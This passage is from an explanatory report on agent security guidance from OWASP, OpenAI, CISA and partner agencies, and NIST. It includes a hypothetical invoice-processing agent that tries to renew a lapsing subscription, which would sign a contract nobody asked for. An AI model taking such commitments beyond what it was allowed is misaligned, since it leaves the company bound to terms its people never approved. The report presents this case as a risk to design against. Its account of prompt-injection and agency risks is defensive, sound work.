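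In this analysis, "isolation" includes information-flow control and designs that separate planning from reading, as well as sandboxes. Li and colleagues based most of their verdicts on documentation and design. They tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms and changed their verdict on two as a result.

### OWASP's lists and government guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, maintains separate lists of the main risks to language-model applications and to agents. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, as TechInformed reports. Another entry, *excessive agency*, covers models with unnecessary tools, permissions or freedom to act. OWASP advises developers to remove what the task does not need, require a person's approval for high-impact actions, and make connected systems check authorization themselves. The *Top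 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and abuse of an agent's identity.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) cites both lists and advises companies to keep authorization effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. In one example, an invoice-processing agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment rules may allow the supplier and the amount, but renewing would mean signing a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI recommends a separate approval for such commitments. It also suggests that companies identify the most serious effect an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision.

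Governments give similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a co-author, had already published David C's advice to plan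 for injections that developers cannot prevent.

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency, NIST, also asked the public how to secure agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents suggested that the government could publish practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

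None of these documents is a law or regulation. OWASP has no power to enforce its lists, and the National Security Agency describes the joint guidance as an information sheet. A company may still have to follow parts of them if a contract or a regulator requires it.
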